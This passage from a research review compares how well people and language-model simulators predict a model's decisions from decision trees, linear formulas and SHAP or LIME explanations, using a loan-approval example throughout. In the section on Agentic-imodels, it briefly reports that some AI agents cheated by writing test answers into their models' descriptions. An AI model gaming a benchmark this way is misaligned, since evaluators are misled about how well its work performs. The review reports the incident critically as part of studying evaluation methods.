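The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on size, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people got more of them wrong. According to the fitted model, someone with a 90% chance of answering a simulation question correctly would have a 69% chance on a counterfactual question about medicines and 62% on one about food. Slack and colleagues found no such drop for trees. The tasks may explain the difference. People reading a tree only had to give the new output, while people answering Lage and colleagues' question had to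 judge the recommendation both before and after the change. The tree task is closer to the situation of an applicant who asks whether a pay rise would make a difference, because the applicant already knows the original decision.

These results come from people who were comfortable with logic. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed only 367. They excluded nearly all the others for making at least one mistake in each of two sets of three practice questions. Slack and colleagues kept 93% of their recruits, so their error rates are probably a better guide to how the general public would cope, for example if a bank sent rules to every applicant.

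### Trees, tables and rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested how well business students could use decision trees, decision tables and rules, none of which the students had experience with. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent, according to Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* Huysmans and colleagues measured the students' speed, accuracy and confidence in their answers. The results favoured decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, report that the study used credit scoring and that users preferred the tables and were more accurate with them.

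The loan tree from the worked example becomes a table with four rows:

| Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Any | Refuse |
| 40 to under 60 | Below 10 | Approve |
| 40 to under 60 | 10 or more | Refuse |
| 60 or more | Any | Approve |

The table shows the refused applicant with an income of 41 and a debt of 15 which changes would lead to approval, which a decision path alone does not. However, tables can grow quickly. A table with five features and three ranges for each could need up to 243 rows, unless some can be merged as they are here.

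Other comparisons favour other formats. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models, and Piltaver and colleagues cite the result as evidence that trees are easier to understand than rules. But the students gave opinions, and people's opinions of explanations have often been a poor guide to how well they predict what a model will do. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) measured performance. Lage and colleagues report that people in that study described a model's local decision boundaries faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists. None of this work establishes a best format for all tasks, but the credit scoring result gives lenders with small models a reason to consider a table.

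Piltaver and colleagues studied only trees and varied their shape. They asked 69 people, including novices and experts in data mining, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The most important influence was what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person must reach to answer the question. It mattered more than the number of leaves, the depth of the whole tree or the number of branches at each split. This fits Slack and colleagues' result for trees, because a tree's operation count depends only on the number of splits along the path.

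The same tree can therefore be easy to trace for one applicant and hard for another, depending on where their paths end. Limiting the number of leaves, as Babbar and colleagues do, controls path length only indirectly. A tree with eight leaves might need three yes-or-no questions for every applicant, or one for some and seven for others.

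## Studies comparing explained black boxes with readable models

Slack and colleagues gave people complete models but no post-hoc explanations, while Hase and Bansal gave them explanations but no tree. To compare readable models with explained black boxes directly, researchers would have to show each to a different group and ask both groups to predict the output. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) came closest to doing this.

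### Trees, formulas and SHAP charts

Bell and colleagues trained models for two decisions that public bodies make. Some predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of secondary school, so the school could offer tutoring. Others predicted whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so tax assessors could choose which homes to inspect. For the education models, they recruited 168 people who worked in schools, and for the housing models, 168 who worked in property rental and leasing.

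Each person saw two of the following four systems, always one readable model and one black box:

- a decision tree, shown as a diagram
- a linear regression, shown as a formula with a cut-off between the two classes
- a random forest (a black box that combines many trees) with SHAP charts
- the same random forest without SHAP charts

All four displays also showed each feature's overall importance. People then read the profile of a student or house and predicted how the system would classify it. This is forward simulation, although each person answered only one such question per system. In another task, they saw a profile with the system's output and chose the feature that most influenced the system overall.

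Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task, and they conclude that a black box can be as explainable as a readable model. On the prediction task, their test result implies that in each field, 33 of the 160 people analyzed were right about only one of their two systems, 20 about one type and 13 about the other. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points, give or take 7.

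However, this comparison groups the tree with the linear formula, and the explained forest with the unexplained one. A bank choosing between a tree and a black box with SHAP would learn more from comparing each system with the tree. The table shows whether people predicted each system's output more or less accurately than the tree's.

| System | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Less accurately (p = .099) | Less accurately (p = .002) |
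| Random forest without SHAP | More accurately (p = .102) | Less accurately (p < .001) |
| Random forest with SHAP | Less accurately (p = .185) | More accurately (p = .092) |

Only two of the six differences are significant, and both favour the tree. Bell and colleagues write that black boxes led to the best performance. A version of the forest did have the top score in each field, but neither version was significantly ahead of the tree. The results for the forest with SHAP point in opposite directions in the two fields. With about 80 people per system and one answer each, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 points.

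The good result for the unexplained forest in education is odd, because people could not have learned its thresholds from a ranking of features. They probably relied on what they knew about schools. A teacher can guess that a student with poor first-year grades is likely to fail. The education models that people saw were right 82% to 87% of the time, so a teacher who gave the true answer would usually have matched the model. Hase and Bansal prevented this by making their models wrong in half the cases. The SHAP charts may also have helped for the wrong reason, because the directions of the bars would have revealed much of the answer if a chart belonged to the profile that people had to classify.

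On the other task, people who saw the tree did worst. Of the 76 who saw the housing tree, 30 thought living area was the most important feature, 24 chose the size of the house above ground and 20 chose its grade. With SHAP, 75 of 88 people chose grade. Bell and colleagues found that readers of the tree tended to pick the feature at the root or at the end of a branch, even though the display also gave the correct ranking. They acknowledge that some people mistakenly thought the question was about the profile in front of them.

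This mistake doesn't necessarily lead to wrong predictions. Overall importance summarizes the whole model, and a person can trace one applicant's path correctly without knowing it. SHAP users had a chart that ranked the features, but they could not tell from that ranking whether the model would approve someone with an income of 39.

Bell and colleagues suspect that readable models overwhelm people with information. In the education study, 53% of people who saw the linear formula reported being confused, compared with 38% for the forest with SHAP, 27% for the tree and 20% for the forest alone. In the housing study, however, people found the tree significantly more confusing than the forest with SHAP. Confused people were much worse at predicting the output, but that doesn't show that extra information caused their mistakes, because someone who finds this kind of task hard might report confusion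 and answer wrongly whatever the display. The confused people who saw the forest alone did do well, which supports information overload, but there were only 14 of them.

### The same predictions from an open and a hidden model

Bell and colleagues' systems differed in both predictions and appearance, so it is hard to know which difference mattered. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem by changing only the display. Participants saw a linear model that predicted New York apartment prices from either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only which features the model used.

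The experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who worked without a model. The rest looked at ten apartments with the model's predictions and the real prices. They then guessed what the model would predict for new apartments before seeing its output. This is again forward simulation, but the model predicts a price instead of a class.

People who saw the open two-feature model guessed its predictions much more accurately than everyone else, but people who saw the open eight-feature model did worst, behind even those who saw no coefficients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high. Opening the eight-feature model certainly didn't help people much, but their significance test doesn't establish that it made people significantly worse than hiding it. The test compares the open eight-feature group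 with the other three groups combined, including the very successful open two-feature group.

The eight-feature model was harder to predict than the two-feature model, even though its six extra features made almost no difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave both models the same starting value and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area. They also chose ordinary test apartments for which the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. People shown the eight-feature model could therefore have ignored the six extra features and reached the same rounded answer. They had no way of knowing this in advance, and presumably either tried to take all eight into account or gave up.

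The study has two limits as evidence about post-hoc explanations. Participants with a hidden model received no LIME weights or SHAP scores, so the study compares an open model with an unexplained one. Participants were also asked only about new apartments, not about changes to a familiar one. An open linear model shows that adding a bathroom raises the predicted price by $350,000, however many other features the model has. A question about that change might have been easy for both groups with an open model, although Slack and colleagues found that people often missed this shortcut with a regression.

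Understanding a model well enough to predict it also didn't help people notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, one test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model valued it at a clearly excessive $1.5 million. People who saw open models stayed closer to this price than those who saw hidden ones, and those with the open two-feature model stayed closest, with an average estimate of $1.48 million. In a later experiment, the researchers added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between open and hidden models largely disappeared. They think the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment.

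Other evidence is more favourable to open models. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues (2019) on a university admissions algorithm. Showing people how the algorithm worked and letting them interact with it each improved their understanding. The measure of understanding included predicting the output after a change in the features, so this result is especially relevant to a loan applicant. But people who saw how the algorithm worked did not feel they understood it better.

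### Ratings and advice

Some experiments include both a readable model and post-hoc explanations but never ask anyone to predict what a model will do. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 people multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would probably do next. A virtual assistant suggested an answer and, depending on the group, gave either no explanation or one of seven kinds, including a decision tree, feature importance scores and a counterfactual.

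The study used no machine learning model. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and made the assistant's suggestion wrong in 5 of the 14 main questions. They also told people that a different assistant answered each question, so a tree that explained one suggestion, unlike a bank's tree, gave people no basis for predicting the next one.

Afterwards, people rated the explanations on 30 statements, for a total score between 30 and 210. Counterfactuals scored 177 on average, feature importance 167, trees 164 and no explanation 158. Probability scores for each answer averaged 145, significantly below every other kind of explanation. Counterfactuals were the only kind to score significantly higher than no explanation. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how many questions people got right, how long they took, or how often they accepted the assistant's suggestion.

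Silva and colleagues' statements did cover simulatability, with one, for example, about being able to repeat the assistant's steps. But agreeing with such a statement is different from repeating the steps, and people's ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the number of questions they answered correctly. The similar scores for trees and feature importance are therefore weak evidence of which would help an applicant predict a bank's decision.

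Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, studied whether people follow advice more when they can read the model behind it. Their 80 participants estimated students' final grades from 0 to 20, saw a model's prediction, and could then revise their estimates. The predictions came from a linear regression, a random forest alone, a forest with LIME, or a forest with a selection of LIME explanations meant to show its overall behaviour. Participants in all four groups improved their estimates, but those given the regression did not use the advice more than the others.

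The regression was also less accurate than the forest, so that result doesn't count against readable models. Burkart and colleagues told people that the regression's advice was wrong by 4.64 points on average, compared with 2.90 for the forest. That gave people a good reason to rely on the regression less, however easy it was to read.

### Reading too much into a correct explanation

A person can also predict wrongly by drawing a conclusion that a correct explanation doesn't support. To test how often this happens, Xuan and colleagues trained a decision tree and a logistic regression on medical data and told 200 people in the UK that the models assessed patients' risk of chronic diseases. About 79% of the participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

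There was no black box in this study. Xuan and colleagues used simple models so that every explanation would be exactly right about the model, which rules out unfaithful explanations as the cause of any mistakes. Each person saw either the tree or the regression, explained in four ways:

- **Model diagram:** the whole tree, or the regression's formula with a table of its coefficients.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how the prediction for one patient changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed.
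- **Counterfactual:** a sentence describing a change that would alter one patient's prediction.
- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.

Xuan and colleagues presented each explanation as describing a new model for a different disease and patient, to stop people combining what they learned from different explanations. People then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, people could use the decision surface to check whether raising a patient's glucose to 135, with everything else unchanged, would move the prediction from low risk to high risk. They could not use feature importance to check whether increasing body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk, because the bars show how much each feature matters but not in which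 direction.

The table gives the share of people who judged each kind of statement correctly. Three figures in the last column are approximations calculated from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

| Explanation | Statement that the explanation settles | Statement that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
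| Model diagram | 50% | about 27% |

Guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time, so only counterfactuals beat guessing on the statements in the last column, and only slightly. Feature importance was the second easiest explanation to understand and the one people most often read too much into. People who understood what the explanations showed were no better at recognising what the explanations left out.

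"Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average. Some may have been reluctant to choose it, but their confidence suggests that reluctance doesn't fully explain the wrong answers. With feature importance and the model diagram, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" to one of those four statements were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. On the other four statements, which the explanation did settle, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't.

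A loan applicant could read too much into a bar chart in the same way, by taking the longest bar as advice on what to change first. Unlike the bars in this study, SHAP scores have a plus or minus sign, but readers may mistake the sign for the direction in which to change the feature. Xuan and colleagues didn't test SHAP, so their study doesn't show how common that mistake is.

People also read too much into the tree. They often assumed that the feature at its root was the most important, as participants did in Bell and colleagues' study. They were significantly worse at recognising the limits of explanations for the tree than for the regression, and Xuan and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from a model that looks simple. For prediction, though, reading too much into a whole tree is less dangerous than reading too much into a bar chart, because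 a reader who misjudges a feature's importance can still find the correct output for any patient by following the branches.

The scores on the other statements, which tested whether people could use the model's structure, are a more serious problem for trees. Only half of the answers for model diagrams were right, with the tree and regression combined. But each explanation came with its own statements, and the ones about model diagrams may have been harder, so the scores don't show that a decision surface is better than a tree for the same question.

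To reduce over-reading, Xuan and colleagues recommend pairing explanations that each provide information the other lacks, such as a counterfactual and a chart of feature importance. They are less hopeful about warnings, because nobody could list everything an explanation leaves out, and readers might not know how to apply the list. This is a challenge for Explanation Cards, which depend on readers understanding stated limits, although each card covers only one piece of advice.

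### Building a general picture from single cases

People can also read too much into additive explanations, such as SHAP and LIME scores, by using explanations of a few decisions to work out how the whole model behaves. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for an "illusion of explanatory depth" about this in people without technical training. The illusion is the belief that one understands something much more deeply than one does. A common sign of it is that people become less confident once they have to use their knowledge.

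Chromik and colleagues found that people shown additive explanations became less confident in their own understanding when the researchers tested it. Xuan and colleagues, discussing the same study, add that its participants drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of individual cases.

In the loan example, the income score for an applicant with an income of 41 can be positive or negative, depending on debt. An applicant who receives only one explanation might expect the score to be the same for everyone with that income, and wouldn't discover the mistake without seeing a second case or having to predict one. Asking applicants to predict a few decisions before they act on an explanation might therefore make them more cautious, even if it didn't improve their predictions.

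### Why the results differ

Differences in the tasks explain much of the disagreement among these studies. People did best when they could read the answer off the display. A SHAP chart ranks the features, so it helped people name the most important one. People given a tree, which has no such ranking, did badly at this. A decision surface shows the output at each combination of two features, so most people could say how a change in glucose would affect the output. Experiments on whether people trust a model or follow its advice can't show which format is better for prediction, since a person may follow a model without being able to predict it.

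A loan applicant who asks about a small change wants to know what the model would output, so the most relevant results come from tasks in which people had to give a model's output. Small readable models did well in these tasks. Participants in Slack and colleagues' study were more accurate with a decision tree than with a regression or a neural network, and those in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study were most accurate with the open two-feature model. In Bell and colleagues' prediction task, no system did significantly better than the tree.

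A readable model's size also affects how well people can predict its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide the best evidence, because their two open models made the same rounded predictions and differed only in the amount of information shown. Their result fits Slack and colleagues' finding that people make more mistakes as the number of operations rises. Size also explains why "readable" models can look bad in one study and good in another. A linear formula with two features and one with eight both count as readable, but most people can use only the shorter one. Trees have some advantage because a reader needs only the features on one path, whereas with a linear formula the reader needs all of them.

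Training seems to make people less likely to read too much into explanations, but it doesn't prevent it. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people with more education were better at both understanding explanations and recognising their limits. However, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which data scientists over-trusted and misused both SHAP and a tool for displaying readable additive models. Knowledge of the subject can also make a poor explanation harder to notice, as it may have done for the school workers who predicted the forest so well without an explanation.

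None of these experiments tests whether people given a tree predict the effect of a small change better than people given an explained black box, when neither group can rely on background knowledge. Researchers could run such a test by keeping the predictions identical, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did. They could show half the participants the loan tree and the other half only its SHAP scores, with neutral names for the features, then ask what happens to the approved applicants with incomes of 41 and 59 if each income falls by 2. Because the two applicants have identical scores, anyone who relied on the scores alone would give the same answer for both and get exactly one right. Participants who saw the tree could get both right, though Slack and colleagues' results suggest that some wouldn't.

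## Language models in place of human readers

A test of the loan tree against its SHAP scores would need a few hundred participants, and every further explanation method would need a few hundred more. Some researchers have therefore replaced the human reader with a language model. In an automated simulation test, one language model (the simulator) predicts another model's output, once without an explanation and once with it. The explanation's gain is

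accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A simulator can make thousands of predictions for little money. It also starts each prediction afresh, which avoids the practice effects that complicated Hase and Bansal's results.

Before language models were good enough to stand in for human readers, researchers trained programs to do so. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), programs that saw the SHAP scores for each test input predicted the model's output 94.5% of the time after a little training and 99.3% after a lot. People have never come close to this with SHAP. But the programs may only have learned to add up the scores, as the paper points out. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein trained programs to imitate text classifiers and also showed them explanations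 of the test inputs. They argue that highlighted words can't leak the answer because the words only repeat the input. This seems too optimistic, since the choice of words can reveal the class. If a method highlights "awful" in a film review that also contains "charming", the output is easy to guess.

### Feature scores and stated reasons

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth compared explanations made by putting feature scores into words with reasons that a model writes for its own answers. They tested both on three small open language models (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5), which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the right response is "NA" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same passage. The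 simulator, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other.

The feature scores came from a version of SHAP that alters parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. A template then quoted the highest-scoring sentence as the one the model mainly relied on. Other templates gave the highest-scoring word, or the sentence and the word together. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the evidence as a more fluent explanation. Each model also stated its own reasons, either by reasoning step by step before answering or by justifying its answer afterwards.

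The table shows the gain in percentage points, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Rewritten evidence | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
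| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Hong and Roth conclude that the unit of evidence matters more than fluency. A word such as "Arthur" means little without its sentence, and rewriting the evidence in better English removed most of the benefit. As an explanation, Llama's step-by-step reasoning corrected 332 of GPT-5-mini's predictions but made 43 correct ones wrong.

The gains depend heavily on the simulator. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's highest-scoring sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, the same gain as from the sentence and word together. Step-by-step reasoning still produced a gain of 17.9 points. With the sentence explanation, the two simulators made the same prediction in only 29% of cases.

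### The missing passage

Much of the gain may come from facts in the quoted passages rather than from information about how the three models work. The paper defines the test as giving the simulator the passage, but the prompts in its appendix contain only the two questions and the model's first answer. An explanation that quotes the passage therefore supplies facts the simulator needs for the other question.

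In one of the paper's examples, the question is who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the model answers "Arthur Woolf". The quoted sentence also gives 1804 as the year Woolf invented a method of reducing heating and cooling. If the other question asked for the date of that invention, a simulator could find it in the quotation without learning anything about the model. The rewritten explanation leaves out 1804, which may be why rewriting made the results so much worse.

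The control that Hong and Roth ran for Llama fits this reading. They replaced the highest-scoring sentence with a random one from the same passage, and the gain was still 4.5 points, more than for Llama's own justifications or for the rewritten evidence. The highest-scoring sentence produced a much larger gain, which they take as evidence that the scores carry information about the model. They may be right, but that sentence is probably the one that contains the answer, and anyone who read the passage could have picked it out. A stronger control would quote the sentence containing the answer without computing any scores, and show the simulator the passage in both conditions.

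Step-by-step reasoning has a similar problem. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. The reasoning improved its predictions by an average of 19.6 points, compared with 21.5 when the reasoning came from the model being predicted. About nine-tenths of the gain therefore did not depend on which model wrote the reasoning, and Hong and Roth acknowledge that most of it comes from information about the task.

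In another experiment, they trained a small language model to imitate each of the three models. During the test, the small model saw the passage and the new question but no explanation. Adding quoted sentences to its training changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points, so the large gains disappeared. Adding step-by-step reasoning still raised accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral, but training on worked reasoning might simply make a small model better at answering questions.

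### Predicting the right answer instead of the model's answer

A simulator can also do well by solving the task itself. Poché and colleagues tested for this with six collections of short texts, including film reviews and professional biographies. They used four open language models with up to 15 billion parameters as simulators. A typical prompt contained 20 texts with a classifier's predictions and explanations, then a new text without an explanation. The explanations were LIME weights, written reasons, or "concepts" (groups of words that stand for a pattern inside the classifier).

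The classifier was wrong on half the texts, so a simulator that always gave the true class would match its output half the time. On film reviews, the simulators' answers matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time, even when the prompt contained only the task and the class names. They matched the classifier's output between 45% and 53% of the time, whatever explanation the prompt included.

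On several other collections, simulators scored above 70% from the class names alone. To score that high, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts misled both. Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions, and any two kinds of prompt led to the same answer 77% to 90% of the time.

The content of the explanations seemed to matter little too. For a classifier that separated dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The simulator's average score was 71.2% with either method. Instructing simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even where their own answer would differ generally made them less accurate.

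Concepts raised accuracy by about one to three points with three of the four simulators. LIME weights significantly improved accuracy with only one simulator, and significantly reduced it with Llama 3.1. Poché and colleagues also compared LIME with nine other attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, and found no significant difference between any two. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators couldn't rely as much on their own judgement. Poché and colleagues don't conclude that simulators ignore explanations altogether.

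Replacing the class names with neutral labels stops simulators from solving the task directly, but it also favors the leaky "explanation" that only names the class. With neutral labels, this explanation beat no explanation by 13.8 points and the best real method by 2.2. With the ordinary class names, it beat no explanation by 0.2 points.

Poché and colleagues recommend the following controls:

- Include more of the classifier's mistakes than would occur naturally.
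- Test an "explanation" that only leaks the label, and distrust any ranking that it wins.
- Use several simulators, favour the more capable ones, and report each one's results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report the size of each gain as well as its significance.
- Choose tasks that are new or difficult, so that the simulator can't rely on what it already knows.

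The simulator should also see everything about the input that the explained model saw. Otherwise, an explanation can score well by supplying the missing parts of the input. Researchers can also separate learning a rule from applying it. In *Pando* (2026), one language model writes a rule based on ten labelled cases and the output of an interpretability tool, and another applies the rule to new cases. A reader can then check whether the rule describes the explained model at all.

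### When models explain themselves

Hong and Roth's earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, shows that people and language models can respond differently to the same kind of test. It used yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge and have no accompanying passage that an explanation could leak. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker simulator and 15 for a stronger one. For 28 people, who saw a subset of the questions with GPT-4's explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The simulators could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. On the questions that people saw, the simulator's answers matched theirs about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips.

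Step-by-step reasoning had no advantage in this study over justifications, which produced a slightly larger average gain. This fits the suspicion that the large lead of step-by-step reasoning in the later paper came mainly from facts in the passage, though the models being explained differ between the two papers.

More capable simulators have less to gain from an explanation, and a bad one can make their predictions worse. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to find its causes. One model misdescribed what a function returned in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained two models on findings like this to explain their own behaviour, then asked five simulators whether particular edits would change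 it.

The explanations the models gave before training didn't help any of the simulators. The explanations they gave after training helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with no explanation. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong simulator already predicted well from the conversation alone, and could work out what a wrong claim implied and predict that instead.

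Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), in which models' explanations of themselves raised simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. That study used structured tables of features, as a lender would, and they suggest that this may explain the difference. The result is encouraging for tabular data, but the study tested language models, which can write out their reasons. A bank would need SHAP or LIME because its neural network or collection of trees can't do this.

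### Reading SHAP scores for a table

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) test a situation closer to the loan applicant's. They trained boosted trees to forecast a household's weekly electricity use from nine features, such as its use in previous weeks. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 the features, the forecast and the SHAP scores for 60 weeks. They then changed the three features with the largest scores and asked the two language models to predict whether the forecast would rise, fall or stay within 5% of its old value.

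The simulators were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP scores and 57.9% when they also had a written account of the scores, but the difference was not significant. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and always answering "higher" would score 46.7%, because the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks. Both conditions included the SHAP scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores helped. A simulator could have inferred from the features alone that a household which used more electricity last week will probably use more this week.

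The simulators were worst at recognising changes that made little difference. They got 19% to 25% of these cases right, though there were only eight such weeks. The loan applicant whose income falls from 59 to 57 is an example.

In a separate experiment, the simulators judged how large the forecast's error was, and some of them received a written explanation from a different week. Their accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, and none of these differences was significant. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase with the right explanation was significant, and the increase with the wrong one narrowly missed significance. This control would be easy to add to other tests, and a bank could use it with human readers by swapping two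 applicants' explanations.

### Trees beside black boxes

No published test appears to have had language models predict the outputs of both a decision tree and a black box explained with SHAP or LIME. In the closest test, from *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o was given a printed description of each fitted model and answered questions about it. It had to work out the model's output at a particular input, what would happen if a feature changed, and which input would produce a given output. The fitted models all predicted numbers instead of classes.

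On 157 questions, GPT-4o answered 69% correctly for an ordinary linear regression, 66% for a tree with eight leaves, 49% for an explainable boosting machine, and 17% for TabPFN, a neural network for tables. The test gave GPT-4o no local explanations of TabPFN, so the low score doesn't show that explained black boxes are hard to predict. Singh and colleagues note that a high score is impossible if the description lacks the necessary information.

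These scores also cover questions about which features matter, so they don't measure prediction alone. But they suggest that the relative difficulty of regressions and trees is different for GPT-4o than for people. GPT-4o did about equally well with both, while people in Slack and colleagues' study did much worse with a regression than with a tree. GPT-4o failed one question about a regression that an applicant might well ask, which was how high or low a feature had to be for the output to hit a target. Singh and colleagues suggest that this would be easier with a tree, because its outputs appear at the leaves.

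They then had AI agents design new models that would score well on the questions. Some of the agents cheated by writing the answers to the test questions into their models' descriptions, which is another case of an explanation that scores well by leaking the answer. These models did much worse on questions the agents hadn't seen.

*VERBA* (2025) asks language models to describe the differences between classifiers. Adding a tree's rules to the prompt improved the results far more than adding the weights of a logistic regression or a neural network. This offers some indirect support for trees, but the comparison didn't include a short list of SHAP scores.

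### From simulators to loan applicants

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) used seven language models to repeat a human study of counterfactual and causal explanations. They reproduced most of the study's conclusions, though the models differed in how closely they matched people. Lukassen and colleagues cite this work and caution that language models are less reliable substitutes for people when a task requires checking numbers. Predicting a decision from feature scores is such a task.

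People probably take the same shortcuts, since the school workers seem to have used what they already knew to predict the forest's outputs when they had no explanation. Confidence also rises faster than accuracy in both people and simulators. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose by two points.

The sizes of the gains don't apply to human readers. A quoted sentence helped GPT-5-mini partly because it revealed text that the simulator couldn't otherwise see, but an applicant already knows their own income and debt. The results also don't show which format people would find easiest, since a language model can do a long calculation that most applicants would abandon.

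Simulators are probably most useful for screening explanations before a study with people. A bank could ask several strong language models to predict the loan tree's decisions with its SHAP scores, with the printed tree, and with neither. If none of the models predict better with the scores than without, a study with people would be unlikely to find a benefit. If they predict well with the printed tree, the bank would still have to test whether its customers can follow the tree.
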